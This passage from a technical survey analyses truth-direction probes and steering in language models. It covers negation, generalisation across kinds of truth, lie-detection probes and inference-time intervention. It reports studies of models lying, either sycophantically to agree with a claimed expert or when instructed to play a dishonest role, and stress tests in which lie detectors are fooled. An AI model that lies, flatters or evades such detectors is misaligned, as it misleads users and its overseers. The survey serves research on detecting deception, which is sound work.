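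In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison correctly labelled more than 95% of the affirmative Spanish statements. The probes transferred well between subjects, but they may have been tracking how probable the text was rather than whether it was true, since the two have a correlation of 0.95 on those statements.

Text probability still confounds more recent probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) made a false answer to a question more likely than a true one by first showing models a series of questions with wrong answers, under a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers. It evaluated eight earlier probes with this test and two others, on role-play and on following instructions. Every probe failed at least one of the three, and many strongly tracked the likelihood of the response or its compliance with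 instructions.

Learning to predict text may lead a model to represent truth as well as probability. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data where true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. Distinguishing true from false helped the model predict the text, and a truth direction emerged. Such a direction can arise this way, although a large model could have learned its own for other reasons.

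### The negation problem

Negated statements raise a more basic doubt about whether probes detect truth at all. The argument runs as follows:

1. A probe that detects truth should work on any statement whose truth the model can judge.
2. A model that can judge "The earth orbits the sun" can also judge "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".
3. Probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones.
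4. These probes therefore detect something else, which goes with truth in affirmative statements but not in general.

Levinstein and Herrmann provided the evidence for the third premise. They trained small neural networks as probes on three late layers of LLaMA 30B, following a design by Azaria and Mitchell, and tested them on topics left out of training. The table shows the probes' accuracy on scientific facts. For the last column, they added the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data.

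| Layer | Affirmative facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with added training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 56 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| 52 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5. Without added training, the accuracies for negated statements about companies were 0.56, 0.46 and 0.43.

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks because only about 3% of the training statements were negated (550, compared with about 16,000 affirmative ones). A probe could ignore negation and still get nearly all of its training examples right. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more examples of negation would probably produce better probes, but doubt that this would remove the other properties that correlate with truth.

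They also tested the unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues on statements paired with their negations. Accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the method's probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it had mostly learned to recognise "not". The method requires the two probabilities in a pair to sum to one without both being a half, and recognising "not" meets this requirement because only one sentence in each pair contains it.

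Levinstein and Herrmann first subtracted each group's average, as Burns and colleagues do to prevent this. A linear probe then gives both groups the same average score before converting scores to probabilities, so it could hardly produce such a large gap. The published figures come from a small neural network, which can use other differences between the groups. The broader objection applies to any type of probe, because many properties besides truth would also give a statement and its negation probabilities that sum to one.

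### General truth and polarity

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, accepted the third premise but gave a different explanation for it. They found that true and false statements separate along two directions, a general truth direction and one whose meaning depends on the sentence's polarity. A simplified form of their account is

$$h \approx b + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

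where $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, $t_G$ is the general truth vector, $t_P$ is the polarity-dependent vector, and $b$ is a part that does not depend on truth. The difference in means is then $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. Averaging the two differences leaves only $2t_G$, which is why training on both kinds of statement helps.

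The polarity-dependent direction separates statements by whether they would be true without any "not", rather than by whether they contain one. For example, it puts "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" on the same side. Marks and Tegmark had suggested that such a feature might represent "close association", since Paris and France go together in both sentences. Text probability follows much the same pattern, so negated statements alone cannot show whether the direction represents an association between two names, the probability of the text, or the truth of the claim before negation.

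Whether a probe works on negated statements depends on which vector is longer. Suppose we use the affirmative difference as a probe. The gap between its scores for true and false negated statements is proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2$$

The probe ranks false negated statements above true ones if $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, does no better than chance if they are equally long, and ranks the true ones higher if $t_G$ is longer. A probe can therefore fail on negated statements even when the model also represents truth in general, so the third premise does not establish the conclusion.

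In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in Gemma 7B, LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-3-8B. "Universal" means that the structure appears in multiple models. Their classifier, which uses both directions, labelled simple statements with 94% accuracy. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether the general direction might be a combination of other features that would fail on different text, such as French. Bürger replied that they couldn't rule this out, but that the direction had worked on new subjects, new types of statement and new final punctuation.

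### How the two directions change through the layers

The balance between general truth and polarity changes across the model's layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on new ones. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on the negated versions was about 0, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. In the middle layers, the probes began to classify negated statements well.

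Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance lay along each direction. At layer 7, the share was about 0.38 for the polarity-dependent direction and 0.10 for general truth. At layer 12, both shares were about 0.33, and by layer 16 general truth had the larger share. If we treat these shares as squared lengths, the formula above gives a negative value at layer 7, about zero at layer 12 and a positive value at layer 16, which fits the probe's reversal and recovery. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong, so their two-dimensional picture describes a stage of processing after which general truth dominates.

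An AUROC of 0 on the negated set is possible only if the early layers already hold information about which city is in which country, but don't apply the effect of "not" to it. Poulis and colleagues say that the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, but a probe for polarity alone would give an AUROC of about 0.5, because every statement in the negated set contains "not".

Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B. The directions from false to true for affirmative and negated city statements were opposite in early layers, at right angles around layer 12, and the same in later layers. Model size made a similar difference. The directions for the two kinds of number comparison were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model but the same in the 70-billion-parameter one.

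Layer choice does not fully explain why the original probes failed. Levinstein and Herrmann used layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, far beyond the relative depth at which Llama 3.1 recovers. Their model was older, and its late layers may not have represented negation well. They also read activations at the last word, where Marks and Tegmark sometimes found clustering by the word itself. However, Levinstein and Herrmann's initial tests at the full stop gave similar results.

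### Which models have a consistent truth direction

The second premise may also fail for some models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that weaker models do not represent the truth of affirmative and negated statements consistently, whatever probe researchers use. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions:

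| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

From Llama 2 13B chat onwards, the four kinds of probe gave almost the same results, which suggests that differences between models matter more than the type of probe.

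The trend is clear, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. Guessing would succeed on about three of the six topics, so succeeding on four is only slightly better than chance. Llama 2 7B succeeded on none, which is below chance and so probably doesn't mean that its activations contain no relevant information. An AUROC consistently below 0.5 would fit a model in which the polarity-dependent direction is still the stronger one.

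Bao and colleagues also used only one layer per model, layer 12 or 13 for Llama 3.1 8B. Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong at layer 12, where the formula predicts results close to chance. The model might therefore pass the test on more topics at a later layer. Bao and colleagues' results show that consistency across negation improves in more capable models, but they don't show that Llama 3.1 8B lacks a consistent direction.

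As a control, Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random ones. Probes for statements about animals had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The probes therefore relied on something the model learned in training, but this could include text probability and associations between names as well as truth.

The probes also transferred to pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". This could happen without the model interpreting the connective, although Bao and colleagues say that interpretation is required. Suppose a probe only reflects how many of the two parts are true. True "and" sentences have two true parts, and false ones have one or none. True "or" sentences have one or two, and false ones have none. For each connective, every true sentence would score higher than every false one, so the AUROC would be 1 even if the model ignored the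 connective. Negation is a harder test because a probe that ignored it would rank false statements above true ones.

Even an imperfect truth direction can help filter answers. Bao and colleagues sampled answers to trivia questions from Llama 3.1 8B, of which 55.3% were correct. Their probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. The filter therefore kept about 93% of the correct answers, but also about 65% of the wrong ones.

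### Arithmetic and counting

Truth directions for facts about cities appear early in the network because the model only has to recall where a city is. Poulis and colleagues tested statements that require calculation, using sums with one, two or three operations and statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. Truth directions for these statements appeared much later. Probes for lists of two cities behaved like probes for simple facts, probably because the model can check whether both cities are in the country without counting.

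The directions also became less distinct as the number of steps increased. At layer 25, the truth direction for each kind of statement accounted for the following share of all the variation in activations:

| Statement | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| One fact about a city | 17.0% |
| Two facts joined by "and" | 29.3% |
| Count over two cities | 3.3% |
| Count over five cities | 1.1% |
| Sum with one operation | 1.0% |
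| Sum with three operations | 0.5% |

When truth accounts for so little of the variation, even a modest imbalance in another property can greatly affect the difference in means.

For counting, nearly all of the drop in AUROC came when the list grew from two cities to three. Probes trained and tested on two-city lists had an AUROC of about 1.0, while those trained and tested on five-city lists had about 0.8. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists. Similarly, probes trained on sums with one operation did worse on sums with two, and worse still on sums with three. Even probes trained on two-operation sums stayed below 0.65 on three-operation sums.

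The model may not know whether the harder statements are true. It has to judge them in one pass, without writing steps, and the wrong answers to the sums are within 10 of the right ones, so a rough estimate is not enough. Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the model could answer these questions, and the harder statements are also longer. The low scores on the hardest tasks are therefore weak evidence about how the model represents truths it knows. The failure to transfer from two cities to five is more informative, because a probe trained on five-city lists showed that the activations contained information about the correct count.

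Simple arithmetic also provides some of the best evidence for a general truth direction. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 over three kinds of statement about cities, one of them negated. Since no AUROC can exceed 1, the probe must have scored at least about 0.87 on the negated statements. The sums share no names or topic with those statements. Text probability would not explain the score either if Llama 3.1 resembles LLaMA-2-70B in tending to give false negated statements a higher probability than true ones.

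### Asking the model to judge

A truth direction also depends on whether the prompt asks for a judgement. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and computed truth directions from the activations at the final colon. For facts about cities, these were almost at right angles to the directions from the statements alone. Different instructions gave similar directions. At some layers, probes trained on the statements alone also did much worse on activations from the prompts that asked for a judgement.

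Their control experiments suggest that the word "Answer" matters more than the question. When they kept the question but removed "Answer:", the directions were again very similar to those from the plain statements. Replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference. The model is about to reply after "Answer:", so the direction there may partly represent the upcoming "Yes" or "No". Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern for refusal. Harm was represented most clearly at the end of the request, and refusal just before the reply.

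The question still has some effect. When Poulis and colleagues replaced it with meaningless words but kept "Answer:", the directions changed less, and transfer between tasks looked much as it did for plain statements. When the prompt did ask the model to judge the statement, probes trained on one-operation sums transferred perfectly to the city facts, and those trained on two-operation sums reached an average AUROC of 0.96. In the Gemma models, transfer instead improved most clearly from counting to simple facts. Asking for a judgement may therefore make the directions for different tasks more similar, but steering with one of them could push the model towards saying "Yes" as well as towards treating a statement as true.

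## Whether one truth direction covers different kinds of truth and lying

The probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on simple sums also separated true from false statements about cities, so at least some truth directions transfer to other subjects. Researchers disagree about how widely they transfer. Some think a model has a universal truth direction, and that probes fail on new data because their training data were too narrow. Others think the model represents correctness separately for each task, in which case more varied training data would not produce a probe that works on new tasks. This matters for detecting lies because nobody can collect examples of every kind of lie in advance.

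### From one dataset to forty

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a linear probe on Llama 2 7B chat using TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. The probe classified 82.3% of new TruthfulQA answers correctly, but averaged only 54.4% on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracy of a difference-in-means probe fell from 77.1% to 50.7% in the same comparison.

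TruthfulQA may be an unusually poor source for a general truth direction. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed directions from the difference between correct and incorrect answers in 12 models. The directions from three tests of ordinary knowledge were similar, but those from TruthfulQA were nearly at right angles to them.

Liu and colleagues then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task, none of which appear in the eight test datasets. Average accuracy rose to 69.2%, or 70.5% for the difference in means. A probe also trained on examples from the test datasets reached 79.1%, so the broader training closed about 60% of the gap between that probe and the one trained only on TruthfulQA. The variety of tasks mattered more than the number of examples, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

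These results don't establish a single truth direction. The probe used the outputs of several attention heads, joined into one long vector, rather than one activation in the residual stream. GPT-4 wrote the false answers for datasets such as TriviaQA, so the probe could have learned to recognise GPT-4's style. Style probably doesn't explain the roughly 71% accuracy on Story Cloze, because that test supplies its own right and wrong endings to short stories. But a wrong ending is implausible rather than false, so the probe may have learned something broader than truth.

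### The case for separate directions

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct, using ten datasets and four models. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.5 on other datasets, but this was almost inevitable because the researchers replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus that value, so 0.3 counted as 0.7. They did this to allow for signals that reverse between datasets.

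Orgad and colleagues' comparison of transferred probes with a simpler method is more informative. The simpler method scores each answer by its lowest logit, where a logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. Transferred probes rarely beat this measure of the model's confidence, except between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of questions about facts. The researchers concluded that models have many "skill-specific" ways of representing truthfulness.

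Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a similar conclusion from seven datasets of general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. In Qwen2.5 7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The similarity was above 0.7 for two general-knowledge datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and probes transferred well between them. Across all pairs, cosine similarity correlated with transfer at 0.59. A probe trained on six datasets still scored much lower on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself, and so did the best weighted combination of the other six probes.

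Both studies tested the correctness of the model's own answers, which Poulis and colleagues distinguish from the truth of statements it is given. A model may get a trivia question wrong because it lacks the fact, or a mathematics problem wrong because it made a mistake in an intermediate step. In either case, it may represent its answer as true. The signs of these errors could therefore differ between tasks even if the model had a single direction for whether it takes a statement to be true.

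### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that both sides are partly right. On their account, a model has some directions that work for every kind of truth, some that work for only one, and others in between. They tested this mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, with true and false examples of five kinds:

- definitional, such as a triangle having three sides
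- empirical, such as water boiling at 100°C at sea level
- logical, such as an inference from two premises
- fictional, such as Frodo carrying the Ring to Mordor
- ethical, where the model judges whether a described action was wrong

Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of claim and transferred well to the other four. The definitional probe, for example, scored 0.99 on empirical claims.

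A shared confound may have contributed to the transfer. For every kind except the ethical one, a language model wrote true claims and then altered them to make false ones, sometimes by adding "not". A probe that detected "not" would have some success on all four. But if a third of the false claims contained the word and no true claims did, such a probe would have an AUROC of only 0.67, far below 0.99. The confound also doesn't easily explain transfer to the ethical examples, where the correct answer can be either "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong".

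The first kind of lying was sycophantic. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated each one with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. In the honest comparison, the same expert preferred the model's original answer, and the model kept it.

In the second setting, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user therefore expected falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies.

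Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying. Of the probes trained on lying, the sycophancy probe scored 0.60 on definitional claims, and the probe from the dishonest-person setting scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth.

Because the labels are reversed in the dishonest-person setting, a probe that tracked only literal truth would have an AUROC near 0 there, and one that tracked whether the model was meeting the user's expectations would have an AUROC near 1. The actual score of 0.55 is close to neither, so the instruction to pretend seems to disrupt the signal that the probes had learned from ordinary statements. The probe from the dishonest-person setting scored 0.28 in the other direction, which would be 0.72 with the labels reversed, so it did carry some information about literal truth.

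The meaning of the sycophancy result depends on whether the model was lying. It may have changed its answer because it treated the expert's view as evidence, in which case a truth probe should not flag the new answer. Llama 3.3 70B switched in only 8.5% of cases, and did so more often when it had been unsure or wrong. Keeping only cases where its original answer was correct gave similar results, but the expert could have persuaded the model in those cases too. The sycophancy probe could also have learned to detect disagreement rather than lying, because the user disagreed with the model's original answer in every lie and agreed with it in every honest case.

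### Sycophancy in base and chat models

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with the base models from which developers had trained them. Probes trained on the four kinds of truth other than ethical had the following AUROCs on sycophantic lying:

| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The probe directions for sycophancy and for the other kinds of truth were also more alike in the base models than in the chat models. Ying and colleagues conclude that training a base model into a chat model separates sycophantic lying from other falsehoods, which might explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

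Another explanation is that this training teaches a model to believe users who claim expertise. The chat model would then represent more of its changed answers as true, and truth probes would separate those answers less well from honest ones. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by asking the model, in a new conversation without the expert, which answer it considers correct. This method could not easily test whether the model continues to believe the expert's answer, but asking in the same conversation and rewarding accuracy could show whether the model still favours its original answer.

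The effect also depends on how the probe is trained. In two Qwen models, it appeared only when Ying and colleagues penalized large probe weights much more strongly.

### What a joint probe can show

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets, it did well on each, including both kinds of lying. They take this as confirmation that domain-general truth directions exist and that the narrower probes had failed to find them.

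This is correct if a general direction is any direction that separates honest from dishonest examples in every dataset. But such a direction doesn't show that the model uses a common representation of truth. Suppose statements of kind A have activations of (1,0) when true and (−1,0) when false, while those of kind B have (0,1) and (0,−1). A probe for A alone, (1,0), gives every B statement a score of 0, so it does no better than chance on B. The joint probe (1,1) classifies both kinds perfectly, even though the truth directions for A and B are orthogonal. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a single probe can easily combine ten unrelated directions in this way.

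Ying and colleagues' joint probe can't be tracking literal truth alone, because it has to classify true statements as honest in the five ordinary datasets and as lies in the dishonest-person setting.

Azizian and colleagues found that one probe trained on all seven of their datasets worked about as well as the sum of seven probes trained separately. They argue that the seven directions must be nearly at right angles, because overlapping probes would have interfered with one another. But seven identical probes would also add up to a probe that works just as well, because the sum would point in the same direction. The result shows that a joint probe could be a sum of dataset-specific ones, and the low cosine similarities and poor transfer suggest that it is.

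Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones. This could explain why steering with a general direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers.

A better test is to train the probe on several kinds of truth or lying and evaluate it on a kind left out of training. In the example above, the direction (1,1) would do no better than chance on a third kind, C, with its own separate axis. The accuracy of about 70% that Liu and colleagues reported on new kinds of task is therefore better evidence for a shared component than success on the training datasets.

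Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, ran this test on lies, also using Llama 3.3 70B. They used six datasets, five of which contained lies and honest answers produced by the model itself. Probes trained on one dataset had an average AUROC of 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the others. Training on five datasets and testing on the sixth gave 0.850. Varied training therefore helps probes detect an unfamiliar kind of lie, but they still do worse on it than on lies like those in their training data.

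Al Zami and colleagues also built a direction without using any of these datasets. They had the model play deceptive and honest roles, and took the difference between its average activations in the two groups. This direction averaged 0.916. Part of its lead over the probes trained on several datasets came from a dataset in which the model denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions. On that dataset, the direction mostly responded to the wording of a denial. Without it, the direction averaged 0.917 and the probes averaged 0.915. Because the direction was built without the test datasets, it can't be a sum of probes for them, so this result is some of the best evidence that different kinds of lying share a component in Llama. The method failed in Qwen2.5 72B, where it scored 0.453.

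Training a probe on more datasets helps only if the datasets don't share the same confound. Many probes, for example, track compliance with instructions. In the compliance test by von Klinski and colleagues, one task asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer used the wrong kind of bracket, while a wrong answer used square brackets. The best probe overall was trained on elementary facts together with answers that conflicted with instructions, which made compliance a less reliable guide to truth in its training data.

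### Separating general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues looked for general and specific directions by repeatedly training a probe and removing what it had found:

1. Train a probe on all the datasets together.
2. Remove the part of every activation that lies along the probe's direction.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat.
4. Do the same for smaller groups of related datasets.
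5. Train probes on individual datasets using whatever information is left.

The first joint direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading, a test in which a model hides the real reason for a trade. The later joint directions also worked across all the datasets. After removing the shared directions, Ying and colleagues still found directions that classified one dataset accurately but were usually near chance on the others. The paper gives the number of shared directions removed as 14 in the main text but 21 or 22 in the appendix.

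A second experiment removed all the linear information about one kind of truth and retrained the probes. Probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data, so those kinds must have some information of their own. Transfer to the removed kind fell to chance, as the method guarantees. Probes still transferred between some of the remaining kinds but not others, which suggests that some directions cover several kinds of truth but not all of them.

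Neither experiment shows that the general directions are single features of the model. In the two-axis example, the first step would identify (1,1) as a general direction, even though it combines both axes. The specific directions may also come from quirks of individual datasets. Once the shared information is removed, a probe can still use any quirk that distinguishes true from false examples in one dataset, such as the way a language model alters logical claims to make them false. Testing on new examples from the same dataset would not reveal this, because they would have the same quirk. A second dataset of the same kind, written by different people, would be a better test.

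### A cosine that predicts transfer

Two probes can have a low or even negative cosine similarity and still rank statements in nearly the same order. Ordinary cosine similarity treats every dimension equally, but activations vary far more in some dimensions than in others. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively use fewer than 100 of the model's 8,192 dimensions. Differences between the probes in the unused dimensions barely affect their scores.

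They therefore weight the cosine by the covariance of the activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ is the probe from the training dataset, $w_B$ is the probe from the test dataset, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.

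Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes are (1,3) and (1,−3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is

$$\frac{1-9}{10}=-0.8$$

so the probes appear to be nearly opposite. The weighted version is

$$\frac{100\cdot 1-1\cdot 9}{100\cdot 1+1\cdot 9}=\frac{91}{109}\approx 0.83$$

The probes disagree about the second coordinate, but it varies so little that the first one largely determines both scores.

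Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five data distributions, the weighted cosine explained at least 95% of the variation, and the ordinary cosine explained between 1% and 55%.

The close fit is less surprising given that the weighted cosine is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe's score for an activation $h$ is $w^\top h$, so the numerator is the covariance between the two sets of scores, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. The probe trained on the test dataset classifies it almost perfectly, so another probe whose scores correlate strongly with that probe's scores will usually classify it well too.

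The measure therefore can't predict whether a probe will detect a new kind of lie before anyone has examples of it. Computing the measure requires activations from the new dataset and a second probe trained on it, which normally takes labels. With those labels, a researcher could directly measure the first probe's AUROC on that dataset.

The low cosine similarities that Azizian and colleagues found between their probes are poor evidence that the probes used different information, because most of the differences could lie in dimensions that hardly vary. They also found that probes restricted to a few coordinates used mostly different ones for different tasks. This is poor evidence too, because if two coordinates rise and fall together, two probes can each use a different one and still give similar scores. However, a better measure of similarity doesn't change the finding that the probes transferred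 poorly between tasks.

The weighting also applies only to reading activations. Steering adds the whole vector, including its components along dimensions that normally vary little, so (1,3) and (1,−3) would push an activation in opposite directions along the second coordinate even though they largely agree as probes.

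## Why the best detector of truth is not the best steering direction

A truth probe only has to detect something correlated with truth, while a steering vector has to change something that later layers use. A model can therefore contain information that a probe can read but that has no effect on the model's choices, a possibility that *Representation Without Control* (2026) raises. Even when a property does affect behaviour, the direction that detects it best can be a poor direction for steering.

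### How a detector cancels noise

Suppose activations have two coordinates, $x$ and $y$. True statements average $(1,0)$ and false ones $(0,0)$, so the difference in means is $(1,0)$. Within each group, both coordinates have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because of something unrelated to truth, such as sentence length.

If we use the difference in means as a probe, the score is just $x$, and the two groups are one standard deviation apart. For normally distributed scores,

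$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $d'$ is the distance between the group averages in standard deviations and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d' = 1$, the AUROC is about 0.76.

Although $y$ has the same average in both groups, it shares much of the noise in $x$, so subtracting some of $y$ cancels some of that noise. The best linear score is $x - 0.8y$, so the best detector is the direction $(1, -0.8)$. The group averages are still 1 apart, but the variance within each group falls to $1 + 0.64 - 1.28 = 0.36$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.6. As a result, $d'$ rises to 1.67 and the AUROC to about 0.88.

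In steering, there is no noise to cancel. Adding (1,−0.8) to the activation for a false statement moves $x$ towards the true average, but it also lowers $y$ by 0.8, even though true statements do not have a lower $y$. If later layers use $y$ for something else, the push disturbs that too. If only $x$ affects the answer, a push of fixed length along (1,−0.8) has 78% of the effect of one along (1,0), because part of the push goes into $y$. The loss can be much larger in a space with thousands of dimensions.

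*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) describes this problem in brain recordings, where a decoder can give a large weight to a sensor that records only noise. The weights can therefore mislead a surgeon who needs to know where a function originates before deciding where to remove tissue. Multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data recovers the pattern that carries the signal. In the example, multiplying (1,−0.8) by the within-group covariance gives (0.36,0), which points along the difference in means.

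The difference in means can still contain confounds, so it is not always a good steering vector. The example shows only that including coordinates that steering should not change can make a detector more accurate.

The example also shows why a probe's own score is a bad measure of steering. A push of length 1 along (1,−0.8) raises the score $x - 0.8y$ by 1.28, while the same push along (1,0) raises it by only 1, so the detector looks like the better steering vector. *RAPTOR* (2026) uses this kind of measure. It increases the strength until a probe gives the concept a probability near 1 or 0, and reports nearly perfect control. But a large enough push along a probe's direction will always move that probe's score, whether or not the model's answers change. Some cases needed a strength of 249, while the medians were between about 4 and 12.

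### Inference-time intervention

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), the first well-known attempt to steer models towards the truth, used a probe for one step and a difference in means for the other. It started from the finding that the best probe on LLaMA 7B classified answers to TruthfulQA's 817 questions with 83.3% accuracy, about 40 points higher than the accuracy of the model's own answers. Li, Patel and colleagues took this as a sign that the model often represents the right answer without giving it.

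Their method works on the outputs of individual attention heads before they join the residual stream:

1. Run the model on each question followed by a true or a false answer, and record every head's output at the last token.
2. Train a probe for each head and keep the heads whose probes are most accurate on held-out answers. They kept 48 of LLaMA 7B's 1,024.
3. For each of these heads, choose a direction $\theta$ and measure $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it.
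4. Add $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to the head's output at every new token.

For step 3, they compared several directions on LLaMA 7B, choosing the best strength for each. The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot score well by always replying "I have no comment". The last column is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the intervention changes the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary text.

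| Direction | Truthful × informative | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Probe | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Difference in means | 42.3% | 0.27 |

The difference in means gained 11.8 points and the probe 4.3, but the difference in means also disturbed the model more, with a KL divergence of 0.27 against the probe's 0.06. For small pushes, KL divergence grows with the square of the strength, so the difference in means pushed about 2.1 times as hard. If the probe's gain had kept growing in proportion to strength, it would have reached about 9 points at the same KL divergence. It probably would not have, since Li and colleagues had already picked the strength at which each direction worked best. Still, the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the direction and how much from pushing harder.

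The other experiments used the difference in means. Steering with it raised the scores of two versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, Alpaca from 32.5% to 65.1% and Vicuna from 51.5% to 74.0%. Vicuna's truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, which implies that its informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%, so some of the extra truthfulness came from saying less. Alpaca's share of informative answers hardly changed.

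Prompting worked better than the intervention when both methods could use only 5% of the questions. The original LLaMA 7B scored 43.5% with the intervention, 49.5% with example questions and answers in the prompt, and 51.4% with both. With vectors from TruthfulQA, the intervention also raised accuracy by 1.5 to 4.7 points on three other question sets.

Later tests found smaller effects in open-ended writing. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, gave Llama 2 7B chat 50 open-ended prompts, each with a truthful and a hallucinated continuation, and measured how steering changed the likelihood of both. They focused on cases where the unsteered model's preference was weakest. In those cases, inference-time intervention raised the normalised log-likelihood of truthful continuations by 0.08 and lowered that of hallucinated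 ones by 0.08. A contrastive activation addition vector against hallucination raised the first by 0.03 and lowered the second by 0.04. Inference-time intervention did separate truthful from hallucinated continuations, but the unsteered model already preferred most of the truthful ones.

Newer methods keep the general idea but change when or where to steer. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) steers only when a classifier detects a need, and outperformed inference-time intervention on two of the same additional question sets. *REAL* (2025) uses a different way to choose which parts of the network to steer, and reports gains over the original method on TruthfulQA.

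TruthfulQA is itself a doubtful measure. *judging by the cover*, an audit of the dataset's answers, found that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, and that the true answers are slightly longer and more hedged. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) found that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, a reply from the TruthfulQA team, says that they designed the original test to compare the probability of each answer separately, and that shortcuts such as picking the odd one out arise when a model sees all the options together. It introduces a new version with two options.

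That reply covers how people score the test, but not directions computed from its answers. A direction that separates TruthfulQA's true answers from its false ones can include a tendency to begin with "No", and adding that direction could raise the score by making the model more contrary or cautious. The gains on other datasets suggest that style doesn't explain the whole effect. But they are much smaller than the gains on TruthfulQA, and Armstrong and colleagues found that TruthfulQA's directions are nearly at right angles to those from tests of ordinary knowledge.

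### Comparing directions at the same side effect

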